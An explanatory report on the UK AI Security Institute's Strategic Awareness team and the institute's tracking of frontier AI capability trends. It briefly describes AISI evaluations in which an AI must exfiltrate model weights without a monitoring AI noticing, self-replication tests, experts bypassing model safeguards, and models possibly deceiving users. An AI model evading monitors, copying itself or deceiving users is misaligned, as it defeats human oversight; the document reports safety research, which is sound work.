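# The UK AI Security Institute's Strategic Awareness team: tracking and forecasting frontier AI for government

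## The team and its job inside the AI Security Institute

The Strategic Awareness team is a small part of the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a research body inside the British government. The team follows the progress of advanced artificial intelligence, studies where that progress may lead, and tells senior decision makers what to prepare for. It has published very little under its own name. The fullest account of its work is in AISI's job adverts for the team.

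The British government launched AISI as the AI Safety Institute in November 2023, at the AI Safety Summit in Bletchley Park. It grew out of a temporary unit that AISI's *Careers* page calls the Frontier AI Taskforce. Nate Burnikell was the unit's head of safety, and his official biography, *Nate Burnikell*, uses its earlier name, the Foundation Model Taskforce. He and Henry de Zoete are now AISI's two directors, and they signed the *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute* (2026) in that role.

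The AI Safety Institute replaced "Safety" with "Security" in its name on 14 February 2025. In *AI Now statement on the UK AI Safety Institute transition* (2025), the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the AI industry, treated the change as a turn towards defence and national security. Beaumont (2025), who became AISI's director after the change, instead described it in *Our 2025 year in review* as a shift to "a clearer, more focused remit".

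AISI was part of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT) for most of its existence. In July 2026 the government decided to divide DSIT's functions among other departments. The Cabinet Office's *Machinery of Government changes* (2026) gives responsibility for AISI to the Cabinet Office, which supports the Prime Minister and cabinet. In August, the AI Security Institute's *Strategy Associate* job advert told applicants that former DSIT jobs would move to one of the new departments. At the end of November, AISI's website still listed DSIT as its parent department.

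The AI Security Institute (AISI) exists to give governments a scientific understanding of the risks of advanced AI. According to its *About* page, it has £66 million a year, more than 100 technical staff, and access to leading models before their release. Such access is rare. *Britain sets AI safety standards*, published by the transatlantic policy think tank CEPA, reports that AISI was the only body outside the United States with access to assess the safety of Claude Mythos, a model that the American company Anthropic judged too dangerous to release. AISI published an evaluation within a week.

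Three terms recur throughout this work. *Frontier AI* means the most capable general-purpose AI systems at a given time, so the systems it refers to change from year to year. An *evaluation* is a structured test of what an AI system can do, or of how well its safeguards hold. In one AISI evaluation, an AI system must finish a legitimate task and also smuggle out a model's weights (the learned numbers that determine how the model behaves) without a second AI noticing. *AGI* (artificial general intelligence) has many competing definitions. The team's one public paper uses it as shorthand for AI that can automate most cognitive labour, a definition that covers neither manual work nor consciousness.

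### What AISI wanted the team to do

Civil service job adverts disappear from the official site when a vacancy closes, and AISI's recruitment page had none for this team in November 2026. The team's past adverts survive mainly as copies on job boards. AISI wrote the text, but it is evidence of what AISI intended the team to do rather than of the team's later work.

The first is the AI Security Institute's *Research Lead- Strategic Awareness* (2025), dated 23 April. AISI wanted the team to keep both the institute and the wider government up to date with the frontier, with a focus on "preparedness for AGI and other advanced AI systems". The team would do this by tracking developments as they happen and by using scenarios for foresight. A scenario is a coherent account of one possible future, which officials can use to test a policy without estimating how likely that future is. AISI expected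 the research lead to start this research and perhaps build a team around it, which suggests that the work was then at an early stage.

Six months later the wording was different. In the AI Security Institute's *Research Scientist- Strategic Awareness* (2025), dated 12 October 2025, the goal had become readiness in government for "the greatest challenges of transformative AI". The team now had four tasks:

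- to make "deep dives" into the largest uncertainties about AI's course and effects;
- to track indicators and warning signals;
- to write briefs for decision makers;
- to give technical help with preparedness and the development of policy.

Some of the changes are mostly in wording. "Tracking of key developments" and "indicators and warning signals" describe much the same activity, although the second phrase implies that someone has decided in advance which developments would matter. Other changes are more substantial, including the switch between "AGI" and "transformative AI". AGI is defined by what it can do, whereas transformative AI usually means AI whose effects on society would be comparable to those of the industrial revolution. A technology could upend the labour market well before it could do most cognitive work. AISI gave no reason for the switch. It also dropped scenarios from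 the description of the mission, while forecasting appeared among the methods a recruit might bring.

The most important addition to the team's job is helping with policy. In April, AISI described a team that would find out what was coming and make sure the right people understood it. By October, it also wanted the team to help with the response. That puts the researchers closer to decisions and makes their influence harder to trace from outside, because advice on a draft policy rarely leaves a public record.

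In both versions, the team's work combines research and communication to prepare decision makers in government rather than to advance the science. AISI told applicants in October that it wanted people who cared more about directly affecting policy than about new ideas "of mainly academic interest", and who liked "scrappy" work with quick feedback. The team has not published many papers, as one would expect from those criteria.

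### Who does what

The adverts describe three kinds of work. Research scientists answer the team's questions, and a recruit might lead on trends and forecasts of AI capability, or on implications such as job losses and loss of control, the danger that AI systems escape human oversight. The adverts list ordinary research methods: literature reviews, expert interviews, surveys, forecasting, and analysis of data and evaluation results. The research lead could also draw on AISI's testing of models, an advantage over most outside forecasters, who have to wait for a model's release. It is not publicly known how much of the unpublished test data the team uses.

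Technical engagement is a separate job, which the AI Security Institute advertised as *Technical Engagement Lead- Strategic Awareness* in the same spring as the research lead post. The successful candidate would decide what to tell whom, and build presentations and interactive demonstrations to do it. The stated aim was to make technical developments "salient to senior decision makers". An official who has read that AI agents can break into computer networks may still give it no priority, and watching one do so may change that. But a vivid demonstration can also persuade people beyond what the evidence warrants. AISI seems to have addressed this by having the engagement lead work alongside the researchers and by asking for technical insight as well as skill at presenting.

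Policy advisers make up the third group. AISI mentions them to applicants only as colleagues, describing them as experienced civil servants who know Whitehall well and can help the technical staff reach the right people. According to the October advert, they work with the research scientists to apply findings to policy.

In March 2026, AISI advertised a fourth post, *Product Lead, Strategic Awareness*, whose holder would be responsible for the team's rapid briefs. Other colleagues would handle briefings in person. A typical day might include writing a quick report on a new model and what it means for different areas of policy, searching online sources for news, or interviewing a "customer" in government about how to improve the briefs. AISI particularly wanted candidates who knew about the capability gap for open-weight models, which is how far the models that anyone can download trail the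 best closed ones. It counted experience in journalism or newsletters as an advantage. Before the interview, candidates had to write about a technical development of the past week and explain its implications to a senior policymaker.

For the research scientist post, AISI wanted someone with what it called a "T-shaped" profile, meaning broad knowledge of frontier AI and its safety and deep knowledge of one subject or method. The subjects ranged from model training and the supply of computing power to geopolitics and AI development outside the West. The methods included quantitative modelling and national security indicators. AISI told applicants for the research lead, engagement lead and product lead posts that they did not need a doctorate.

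The pay is high for the civil service. In April 2025 AISI offered total packages from £65,000 at the lowest grade to £145,000 at the highest. The AI Security Institute's *Research Scientist- Strategic Awareness*, a fuller copy of the October advert, has the same scale. Base salaries ranged from £35,720 to £68,770, and a "technical talent allowance" made up the rest. At the top grade, the allowance of £76,230 was larger than the base salary. The scale covered a whole research unit, so it does not show what any member of the team earns. AISI offered £85,000 to £95,000 for the product lead.

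The technical engagement lead faced stricter vetting than the research lead and research scientist. The two research posts required Security Clearance, which requires at least two years of UK residence, and a willingness to undergo Developed Vetting, a deeper check that usually requires ten. The technical engagement lead needed Developed Vetting from the start, and AISI warned that this would largely restrict the post to UK nationals. It cited the "unique nature of this role" but did not elaborate. The most likely explanation is that someone who briefs senior officials face to face will hear and need to discuss more secret material than someone who analyses trends.

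### Its place in the institute

*Our Research Agenda*, which sets out AISI's research programme, does not include Strategic Awareness. The agenda covers six fields of risk, including cyber misuse, autonomous systems and societal resilience, as well as two lines of work on measurement and three on solutions (safeguards, control and alignment). It was out by 6 May 2025, when the trade association techUK (2025) discussed it. The team already existed, since AISI had been recruiting for it only weeks earlier. AISI states in the agenda that it cannot publish the full scope of its work. It may also have left the team out because the team mostly serves readers inside government, while the agenda was meant to attract outside collaborators.

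The agenda does use a similar phrase, "state awareness", for the first of three routes by which AISI hopes its research as a whole will have an effect. This route means sharing findings with policymakers in the UK, the United States and elsewhere so that they understand the current situation and can act on it. Every AISI research group can contribute to it. The Strategic Awareness team's main work falls under this route, but the agenda doesn't make the team the only or even the principal channel.

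Other parts of AISI also look ahead, so a forecast from AISI does not necessarily come from Strategic Awareness. In its agenda, AISI assigns the prediction of new models' capabilities to its Science of Evaluations group and the study of threats to the labour market to Societal Resilience. In May 2026 it published a report, labelled Model Transparency, on whether AI systems will become harder to oversee.

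Strategic Awareness is separate from the Strategy team at the AI Security Institute (AISI), which had nine members in March 2026, according to the institute's *Strategy Lead* advert. The Strategy team sets the institute's direction, secures political support for it, and leads on AI security advice to ministers that spans several subjects. When a minister receives a paper from AISI, the Strategy team may well have written it, even if some of the analysis came from Strategic Awareness.

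For most of this period AISI also had an unusually direct link to the Prime Minister, because its chief technology officer, Jade Leung, was also the Prime Minister's adviser on AI. The October advert presented working with that adviser as an attraction of the job. Leung gave up both posts at the end of September 2026, according to the Cabinet Office's *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute* (2026). She became vice-chair of AISI and security adviser to a new AI Taskforce at the centre of government, so the link remains but is less direct.

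### People and credit

AISI has not made public who leads Strategic Awareness or how many people work in it, though in October 2025 it described the team as "steadily growing". The latest known public mention of the team under this name is the product lead advert of March 2026. AISI has not said publicly whether it has since renamed, merged or reorganised the team. The lack of a current vacancy doesn't show whether the team has changed, because AISI had no open research posts of any kind in November 2026.

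The team's one public paper gives the closest available indication of who its members are. AISI posted *Mapping the limitations of current AI systems*, a study based on interviews with experts, under the label "Strategic Awareness" on 23 October 2025. Max Heitmann, Ture Hinrichsen, David Africa and Jonas Sandbrink wrote it, but some of them may be from other teams or from outside the institute.

Credit for AISI's best-known publication in this field, the *AISI Frontier AI Trends Report (2025)* of December 2025 (D'Cruz, Pearson and colleagues, 2025), is shared even more widely, among more than 60 authors. They are listed in roughly alphabetical order of first name, so the order doesn't show who led the work. AISI files the report under "Organisation" rather than under any research team, and Beaumont also presented it as an achievement of the whole institute. Of the four people who wrote the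 limitations paper, only Sandbrink is listed as an author. No public source shows that Strategic Awareness was in charge of the report, although its subject fits the team's remit closely.

| Output | Public attribution |
|---|---|
| *Mapping the limitations of current AI systems*, October 2025 | AI Security Institute, under the Strategic Awareness label |
| Frontier AI Trends Report, December 2025 | D’Cruz and colleagues, from across AISI, with no lead team |
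| Estimates of the trend in AI cyber capability, 2026 | AI Security Institute |
| AI 2030 Scenarios | AISI jointly with other government bodies |

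## How progress is tracked and projected

In its public work, AISI tracks frontier AI in two ways. The first, used in the Strategic Awareness team's October 2025 paper, is to identify what AI still does badly and consider what evidence would show that each weakness is going away. The second is to measure how long a task AI can complete and extend the trend. The team borrowed a trend of this kind for its paper, and AISI has since published its own for cyber tasks.

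### What AI could not yet do

In *Understanding AI Trajectories* (2025), Heitmann, Hinrichsen and colleagues asked which limitations separated the AI of September 2025 from systems that could automate most cognitive labour. They reviewed the literature, interviewed experts inside and outside AISI, and held a workshop with the institute's research unit. They used this work to draw up eight indicators, which are observable signs that AI is overcoming a particular limitation. For each indicator, they assessed the existing evidence and suggested what further evidence would help. They attributed much of the progress so far to greater computing power and expected that trend to continue, but were unsure how much of the remaining progress would need new research ideas.

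The choice of experts biases the paper towards one side of that question. Some researchers think that scaling up large language models will be enough to produce AGI, and others think it will take a fundamentally different approach. The AI Security Institute said that the team mostly interviewed people from the first camp, because it wanted to study the barriers to AGI in the fairly near future, and warned against reading the result as the full range of expert opinion. An expert from the other camp might have named a barrier missing from the list, or doubted that progress on the listed ones would be enough to produce AGI.

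In its summary of the paper, AISI discusses the limitations under six headings, one of which is work that is hard to verify. When a computer can check answers, as in mathematics or coding, developers can train a model by rewarding correct ones. A strategic decision may take years to play out, and even then it is hard to say which action caused the result. AISI's example of progress on hard-to-verify work was an officially judged win in a competition that no computer can mark, such as an essay prize.

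Models also struggle with long tasks, which require them to stay on task for hours or days and correct their own mistakes. AISI proposed tracking benchmarks of task length and testing whether their trends hold outside software. It also suggested searching models' written reasoning for deliberate efforts to stay on task. For complex environments, where a worker has to deal with other people and unexpected obstacles, AISI relied on field tests. In Anthropic's Project Vend, a Claude model ran a vending machine and failed to make a profit. In AI Village, teams of AI agents took on jobs such as raising money for charity.

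Reliability matters more as tasks get longer, because small errors compound. A system that gets each step right 99% of the time will complete 100 steps in a row only about 37% of the time. AISI listed several benchmarks for long chains of reasoning and for hallucinations (false statements that a model presents as fact). It noted that hallucinations don't always reflect a lack of ability, since training may have rewarded confident claims or the model may be deceiving its user on purpose. A falling error rate may therefore not mean that a model has become more capable.

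Under adaptability, AISI considered how well AI learns on the job. Some of the experts thought AGI would be impossible without "continual learning", in which a model keeps improving from experience after its release. The proposed evidence included tests of how well models use long histories, and the spread of self-modifying models from laboratory demonstrations to practical use. On original insight, the last heading, most of the experts agreed that AI's failure to produce new, scientifically valuable ideas was a major shortcoming. AISI suggested watching for AI-written papers in leading journals and for more AI-generated hypotheses that survive testing. This shortcoming is especially important because some of the experts saw AI that does AI research as one of the most likely routes to AGI.

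AISI's summary sets no threshold for any of these signs, so readers have to decide for themselves when AI has overcome a limitation. In October 2025, AISI judged that AI had advanced significantly in every category but had further to go in each before it could reliably automate most cognitive labour.

AI models were still weak at hard-to-verify work in November 2026. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR, a research non-profit that tests AI models, asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff found none of them useful. The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. METR chose these tasks for their relevance to AI research, so they are a narrow sample of professional work.

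The failed evaluations are also relevant to original insight, because a useful evaluation needs a new idea as well as sound judgement. The weaknesses in insight and judgement may share a cause. Training by reward has driven gains in coding and mathematics, but is harder to apply to tasks such as choosing a new research direction, where success is ill-defined or slow to confirm.

### Measuring AI by the length of a task

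The team used a measure called the time horizon for its long-task indicator. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines it as the length of task at which an AI agent is expected to succeed at a stated rate, usually 50% or 80%. Task length is the time a human expert needs, so a model with a two-hour horizon may finish a two-hour task in minutes.

Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, began by timing people with relevant expertise on three sets of software and research tasks. The shortest took a second and the longest 16 hours. AI models then attempted the same tasks, with about eight runs per model on each, according to Epoch AI's *METR Time Horizons*. The last step is to fit a curve to each model's results that relates its chance of success to the logarithm of the human time. One can write the curve as

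P(L) = 1 / (1 + (L/H)^k)

where L is the length of the task, H is the model's 50% horizon, and k sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. When L equals H, the chance of success is one half.

The horizon is much shorter at higher levels of reliability. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, published that February, puts the best systems' horizon for software tasks at just over two hours for a 50% success rate, but at 25 minutes, about a fifth as long, for an 80% success rate.

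Kwa and colleagues found that the 50% horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019, possibly faster since 2024. To project this forward, one assumes that the doubling time stays the same:

H(t) = H₀ × 2^(t/d)

Here H₀ is the horizon today, t is the number of months from now, and d is the doubling time in months.

*I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) reported that Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released in February 2026, had a time horizon of about 12 hours. A working month is about 167 hours, which is 14 times as long, or 3.8 doublings. If the horizon doubles every seven months from that release, AI would reach month-long tasks after about 27 months, in the spring of 2028. If it doubles every four months, that would take 15 months, until May 2027.

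In October 2025 the AI Security Institute used the seven-month doubling trend to suggest that models would complete month-long tasks, with 50% reliability, "by 2030". That fitted the evidence at the time, since OpenAI's o3 had a horizon of about 110 minutes in spring 2025, and doubling that every seven months reaches a working month in early 2029. Even at the seven-month rate, a calculation from a more recent starting point now gives an earlier date, because the horizon has grown faster than that rate since o3.

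These dates are less precise than they look, because the 95% confidence interval for Opus 4.6's time horizon ran from 5.3 to 66 hours. From the lower end, models would reach month-long tasks between late 2027 and early 2029, depending on the doubling time; from the upper end, they would do so in the second half of 2026. If the fivefold gap between the 50% and 80% horizons persists, models would reach 80% reliability on month-long tasks nine months after 50% at the fast pace and 16 months after at the slow one.

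The measure is hard to predict. In January 2026, Cotra, who works at METR, gave a median forecast of 24 hours for the end of the year, with an 80th percentile of 40 hours. By early March, Opus 4.6 had already reached half her median, and she judged her forecast much too conservative.

### How far the trend can be trusted

Recent checks support METR's estimate of how fast time horizons are growing more strongly than its estimate of any single horizon. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reanalysed METR's data to allow for uncertainty about how long people take to complete the tasks. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. The horizons could be off by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, and counting failed human attempts raised them by 28% to 47%. The doubling time could still be biased if METR gave its harder tasks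 to more skilled people.

A doubling of the time horizon may not mean the same thing everywhere on the scale. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) re-estimated how the time a task takes humans relates to its difficulty for AI, using 228 tasks and 26 AI systems. Between two and 30 minutes, longer tasks were hardly any harder for AI. Going from three minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases. A trend fitted across the whole range mixes easy doublings with hard ones, so extending it to month-long tasks calls for caution.

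The trend also comes mainly from software tasks. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) applied the same method to other domains and found similar horizons in mathematics, but far shorter ones for tasks that require a model to operate a computer by sight. In January 2026, METR put that gap at 40 to 100 times. A model could have a month-long horizon in software and a horizon of a few hours in other office work.

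As models improve, evaluators also run out of tasks hard enough to test them. METR warned in March 2026 that its results were becoming more sensitive to choices in the analysis. Correcting one modelling mistake had lowered recent models' 50% horizons by up to 20%, with less effect on older ones. METR has since added much longer and more open-ended tasks. The resulting update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), reported that the abilities relevant to AI research were also getting harder to measure. Newsroom America described some capabilities as still growing exponentially.

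The projection also assumes that d, the doubling time, is constant. The post *METR Time Horizons: Now 10x/Year* estimated that horizons were growing about tenfold a year, up from threefold before 2024, and expected growth to slow in 2026 or 2027 as developers used up an easy source of gains in training. But METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimated that capabilities were advancing at about twice their earlier rate, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reported METR's view that AI's own contribution to research probably explained most of the speed-up. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so outsiders can't check the estimate properly. If it is right and also applies to time horizons, a fixed doubling time would give dates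 that are too late.

### AISI's cyber estimates

AISI has revised its own trend in the same direction. In November 2025 it estimated that the time horizon for cyber tasks was doubling every eight months. By February 2026 it had shortened that estimate to 4.7 months, measured from late 2024. Two newer models, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, then performed well above both trend lines. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* says it is not yet clear whether these results are an isolated jump or the start of a faster trend.

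A horizon that doubles every d months grows by a factor of 2^(12/d) in a year, which is about 2.8 for the November estimate of eight months and 5.9 for the February estimate of 4.7 months. Over two years the factors are about 8 and 34, so an official who planned around the November figure would have expected less than a quarter of the growth implied by the February one.

AISI follows METR's method but uses a success threshold of 80%. Its tasks require a model to find and exploit a weakness in a self-contained system, which tests only some of the skills a real attacker needs. For example, AISI estimates that Claude Sonnet 4.5 would succeed 80% of the time at similar tasks that take an expert 16 minutes, within a limit of 2.5 million tokens. Tokens are the pieces of text that a model reads and writes, so the limit caps how much work it can do on each task.

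That cap lowers the scores. AISI has allowed up to 100 million tokens in its larger simulated attacks, and expected performance to keep improving beyond that. It keeps the low cap to compare old models with new ones, and because without it the newest models succeed too often for AISI to calculate a horizon. The cap is reasonable for a study of trends, but it means the published horizons understate what a well-funded attacker could get out of the same model, and newer models gain the most from extra tokens.

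AISI timed experts on just over a third of its tasks and relied on experts' estimates for the rest. It acknowledged that the estimates could be too high or too low, and that other experts might have been faster or slower than the people it timed. It still considered human times a more objective measure of difficulty than the alternatives. The measure is weakest at the top of the scale, where only six tasks take eight hours or more and few people have been available to be timed on them. Mythos Preview solved all six on every attempt, even with the cap. GPT-5.5 did the same on five, and on the sixth once AISI removed the cap. When a model solves every task, AISI can tell that its horizon is long but can't measure how long.

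The trend before Mythos Preview doesn't depend on any one model. When AISI left out each model in turn, the doubling time stayed between 4.1 and 5.0 months. AISI also tested models on its cyber ranges, simulated company networks in which an attack takes many steps. A newer version of Mythos Preview completed one range in six of ten attempts and a second, which no model had solved before, in three of ten. Those networks had no active defenders, and AISI said its evidence did not show how models would fare against defended systems.

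Outside researchers have found a similar pace. According to The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find*, the firm Lyptus Research tested models on 291 tasks with the help of ten security professionals. It estimated a doubling time of 9.8 months since 2019 and 5.7 months since 2024. Raising the token limit from two million to ten million per task increased GPT-5.3 Codex's horizon from 3.1 hours to 10.5 hours, which equals about ten months of progress at the pace Lyptus estimated since 2024.

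| Estimate | Tasks | Success rate | Doubling time | Growth per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kwa and colleagues, since 2019 | Software | 50% | 7 months | 3.3 times |
| AISI, from METR's data since late 2024 | Software | 80% | 4.2 months | 7.2 times |
| AISI, November 2025 | Cyber | 50% and 80% | 8 months | 2.8 times |
| AISI, February 2026 | Cyber | 80% | 4.7 months | 5.9 times |
| Lyptus Research, since 2024 | Cyber | 50% | 5.7 months | 4.3 times |

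### Dates, probabilities and triggers

Most forecasts of broader milestones give later dates than these trends. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026) reviews these forecasts for the research organisation RAND. Prediction markets and models based on computing power put AGI in the 2030s. In a 2023 survey of AI researchers, the median date for machines that outperform humans at every task was 2047, 13 years earlier than in the 2022 survey.

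These dates are compatible with a month-long software horizon in 2027 or 2028, because succeeding on half of a set of software tasks is much easier than outperforming humans at every task. The team's own definition of AGI is also much less demanding than that, since it requires only *most* cognitive labour. Wording can move such estimates by decades. In the same survey, the median date for the full automation of labour was 2116. The researchers also gave their answers long before METR's findings at Anthropic.

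AISI has no known public forecast that attaches a probability to a date. The closest is its "by 2030" projection, in which it extends METR's trend without saying how likely that trend is to hold. AISI describes its cyber curve as "not a future prediction", and GO-Science's *AI Scenarios 2030*, on which it collaborated, makes the same disclaimer. Cotra gave percentiles, so she and others could see within weeks that she had been too conservative. Without forecasts of that kind, outsiders cannot judge how well AISI predicts. The team listed forecasting among the skills it wanted from recruits, so it may make such estimates for readers inside government.

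Sarma and colleagues support concrete triggers, such as AI completing software projects of several weeks on its own, but they would use them to prompt a reassessment of a plan rather than to set policy automatically. In their view, a capability matters for security only if it changes the existing balance of risk, for example between attackers and defenders. They also argue that several imperfect signals are better than one definitive metric, since leading benchmarks often stop being informative within two years.

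AISI's cyber work shows the problem with an automatic trigger. Suppose ministers had agreed to tighten security rules once a model's cyber horizon passed eight hours. On Lyptus's figures, GPT-5.3 Codex would have fallen well short with two million tokens and passed easily with ten million. The policy would have depended on the token limit, which researchers choose in order to compare models.

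## What the Frontier AI Trends Report measured and found

For its first two years, AISI mostly kept its test results within government and the AI companies, according to its *5 key findings from our first Frontier AI Trends Report*. The Trends Report, published in December 2025, was its first public account of the patterns in those results. It covers more than 30 models, most of them large language models, released between 2022 and October 2025.

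### How AISI made the report

The AI Security Institute had models answer written questions, write instructions for laboratory work, and act as agents, carrying out many steps on their own in software projects and simulated computer networks. Specialists tried to defeat the models' safeguards, and members of the public took part in surveys and trials. On most capability tests, each model attempted each task ten times, according to the institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report*.

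Many of the charts have a line for the best score so far. At any date t, its height is

B(t) = the largest sᵢ among all models with rᵢ ≤ t

where sᵢ is the score of model i and rᵢ is its release date. The line can never fall, because later dates only add models to the comparison, and adding a number to a set can't lower its maximum. A weak new model leaves the line flat. That makes sense for tracking the frontier, but the line says nothing about typical models, and a score that was high by luck stays in it until a better one comes along.

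The error bars cover one source of uncertainty. AISI first calculated a model's success rate on each task, such as 0.3 for three successes in ten attempts. It then took the standard deviation of those rates, s, and divided it by the square root of the number of tasks, n:

standard error = s / √n

With 25 tasks and a standard deviation of 0.4, the standard error would be 0.08, or eight percentage points. This is roughly how far a model's average might move if AISI had picked other tasks of the same kind. It doesn't account for mistakes in the human baseline or the possibility that a model would have done better with other tools. The formula also treats tasks as independent, so the error bars are too short if several tasks depend on the same skill.

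AISI dated each result by the model's first release, but it tested later versions of some models released before 2025. The scores for those models may be too high for their dates, which would make progress look slower than it was.

The report names no models or companies and leaves out the details of high-risk tests. AISI warned that the report "should not be read as a forecast". In its summary of the findings, AISI said that the trends might not continue but that people should take seriously the possibility that they will.

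### What the tests found

AISI sorts its cyber tasks into four levels by the experience a person would need to do them. The report's glossary defines the second level, apprentice, as one to three years of professional experience, though its list of milestones gives less than one year. The best models completed under 9% of apprentice-level tasks in late 2023 and 50% in the third quarter of 2025. In the second quarter of 2025, a model completed an expert-level task for the first time. Such tasks are meant for someone with at least ten years' experience, but completing one is a much smaller achievement than working at an expert's level in general.

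Progress on software was similar. In late 2023, the best models succeeded less than 5% of the time on tasks that would take a human expert at least an hour. By mid-2025 the rate was 42%, according to the PDF edition of the AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* (2025). The tasks had clear goals, which many real software projects lack, and AISI relied on experts' estimates of how long each would take.

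AISI wrote two private sets of open-ended questions, one on biology and one on chemistry, each with more than 280 questions on subjects such as experiment design and laboratory technique. Experts with doctorates or equivalent experience scored 38% on biology and 48% on chemistry. A model first beat the biology experts in early 2024 and the chemistry experts in the third quarter of that year. By 2025 the best biology score was about 60% above the expert baseline.

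That last figure is relative to the experts' score of 38%, not a gain of 60 percentage points, so the model scored about 61% (1.6 × 38%). The AI Security Institute also reported that models scored almost 90% higher than experts on questions about fixing failed experiments. The experts scored 44% on those questions, so the models scored about 83%.

Scores measured relative to experts aren't comparable across tests, because the highest possible score depends on how well the experts did. On a test where experts score 38%, a perfect model would score 163% above them. On one of AISI's tests of advice based on laboratory photographs, experts scored 64%, so no model could score more than 56% above them.

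A model that answers questions correctly may still be unable to help someone do an experiment, so AISI also asked models to write protocols, the step-by-step instructions for laboratory work, and scored them out of ten. A score below five meant the protocol lacked something essential. Models first produced feasible protocols in late 2024, and AISI confirmed in a laboratory that a selection of them worked.

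AISI also asked people without a scientific background to write a virology protocol. The odds of writing a feasible one were 4.7 times as high for those using frontier models as for those using only the internet, with a confidence interval of 2.8 to 7.9. Odds are the chance of success divided by the chance of failure, so this doesn't mean that 4.7 times as many people succeeded. If 20% of the internet group had succeeded, for example, the ratio would imply 54% in the AI group, with an interval of 41% to 66%. Even the low end would be a large effect. But a good written plan is only part of an experiment. AISI also found that novices with a model's help can succeed at hard laboratory tasks, but it gave no figures for this.

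The self-replication tests, which concern loss of control, measure skills that a model would need to copy itself across the internet, such as getting access to computing power. On 11 of AISI's 20 tests, the best model of early 2023 succeeded less than 5% of the time, while by summer 2025 two models succeeded more than 60% of the time. The models did best at the early stages, obtaining money and computing power, and worst at copying themselves onto new machines and keeping access to them.

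A model that averages 60% across the stages could replicate itself much less often than that, because it has to complete every stage. With four independent stages at 60% each, the chance of completing all of them would be about 13%, and a model that was weaker at the last stages could do worse. AISI's tasks were also simplified, and the models did not have to avoid detection, as they would in the real world.

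The safeguard result comes from comparing two models released six months apart. Expert testers needed ten minutes to find a method for bypassing the first model's safeguards across a range of requests related to biological misuse, and more than seven hours for the second. AISI had found such a method for every system it tested. The UK government press release *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet* described the change as a "roughly 40-fold improvement" between generations of models.

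That description is too generous, partly because AISI didn't say whether the same company had made both models, so some of the difference between them may be due to the developer. AISI also found that some recent systems still had weak protection, and that defences against biological misuse were often much stronger than those against other misuse. In a separate comparison, a model's general capability explained only about 10% of the variation in how well it resisted attack. AISI attributed the differences mainly to how much work developers put into their defences, so more capable models won't necessarily have better safeguards.

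The report also covers AI's effects on society. In a survey of 2,028 people chosen to match the UK census, 33% had used AI for companionship, emotional support or social interaction in the past year. Most of that 33% were occasional users, since only 8% of respondents did so weekly and 4% daily. The executive summary rounds the 33% up to "over a third".

*Large Language Models in the UK*, a December 2025 survey by Enock and Margetts, found that 31% of regular users turned to language models for personal and emotional support. AISI's figure is similar but is a share of all participants, so the similarity doesn't confirm either figure. AISI helped fund the survey but had no part in its design or analysis, according to the Oxford Internet Institute's *UK adults increasingly seek emotional support and companionship from AI*.

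### The gap between open and closed models

Anyone can run an open model privately and remove its safeguards. The time open models take to catch up with closed ones is therefore a rough measure of how long defenders have to prepare. For the Trends Report, the AI Security Institute counted the months it took an open model to equal each leading closed model's score.

Open models trailed the frontier by about four months on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, which combines eight benchmarks in areas such as mathematics, coding and reasoning. The gap was eight months on METR's time horizons, which AISI treated as an upper bound. AISI suggested that the two results may differ because developers behind the frontier tune their models more heavily for well-known benchmarks, or because open models are worse at the long, multi-step tasks that METR uses.

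If developers are tuning for benchmarks, the four-month figure makes open models look better than they are, and eight months is the safer guide to their general ability. If open models are instead worse at long tasks, both figures could be right, and officials would need to know which kind of task a particular threat involves.

The method also has a weakness that AISI did not discuss. It measures a closed model's lead only after an open model has caught up. Some closed models still had no open equal in the third quarter of 2025. If one of them keeps its lead for a long time, that lead will not affect the estimate until it ends.

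By July 2026, AISI had publicly estimated from its own cyber tests that leading open-weight models were four to seven months behind the frontier (*How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*). The gap had been six to ten months for open models released between January and September 2025. On 70 short tasks, the open model GLM-5.2 performed about as well as Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex, which had come out four months earlier. DeepSeek V4-Pro matched Claude Opus 4.5, released five months before it.

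The gap was wider on The Last Ones, a simulated 32-step attack on a company network that would take a human expert about 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got as far as Opus 4.5, which is almost seven months older, and DeepSeek V4-Pro did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5, released seven months before it. AISI gave this result less weight because it has far fewer simulated networks than short tasks. It also could not tell whether the open models stalled because they lacked hacking skill or because they lost track of a long plan.

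The Trends Report's figure of four to eight months covered general ability, so those from July do not update it. The July figures also do not show how soon an open model will match the large jumps in cyber capability that Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 made in April 2026.

### What later results have overtaken

The report's most outdated finding, published in December 2025, is that models still struggled with realistic multi-stage attacks on whole networks. AISI had divided one simulated attack into nine stages and published results for the first three, testing each separately. Models were getting better at the easiest of the three but rarely succeeded at the other two.

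Four months later, Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete The Last Ones. AISI then built harder networks. *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (AI Security Institute, 1 December 2026) reported that the two OpenAI models had solved the hardest of these, Zero Energy. It has stronger security than The Last Ones, and AISI did not plant a way in. The older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every attempt at Zero Energy.

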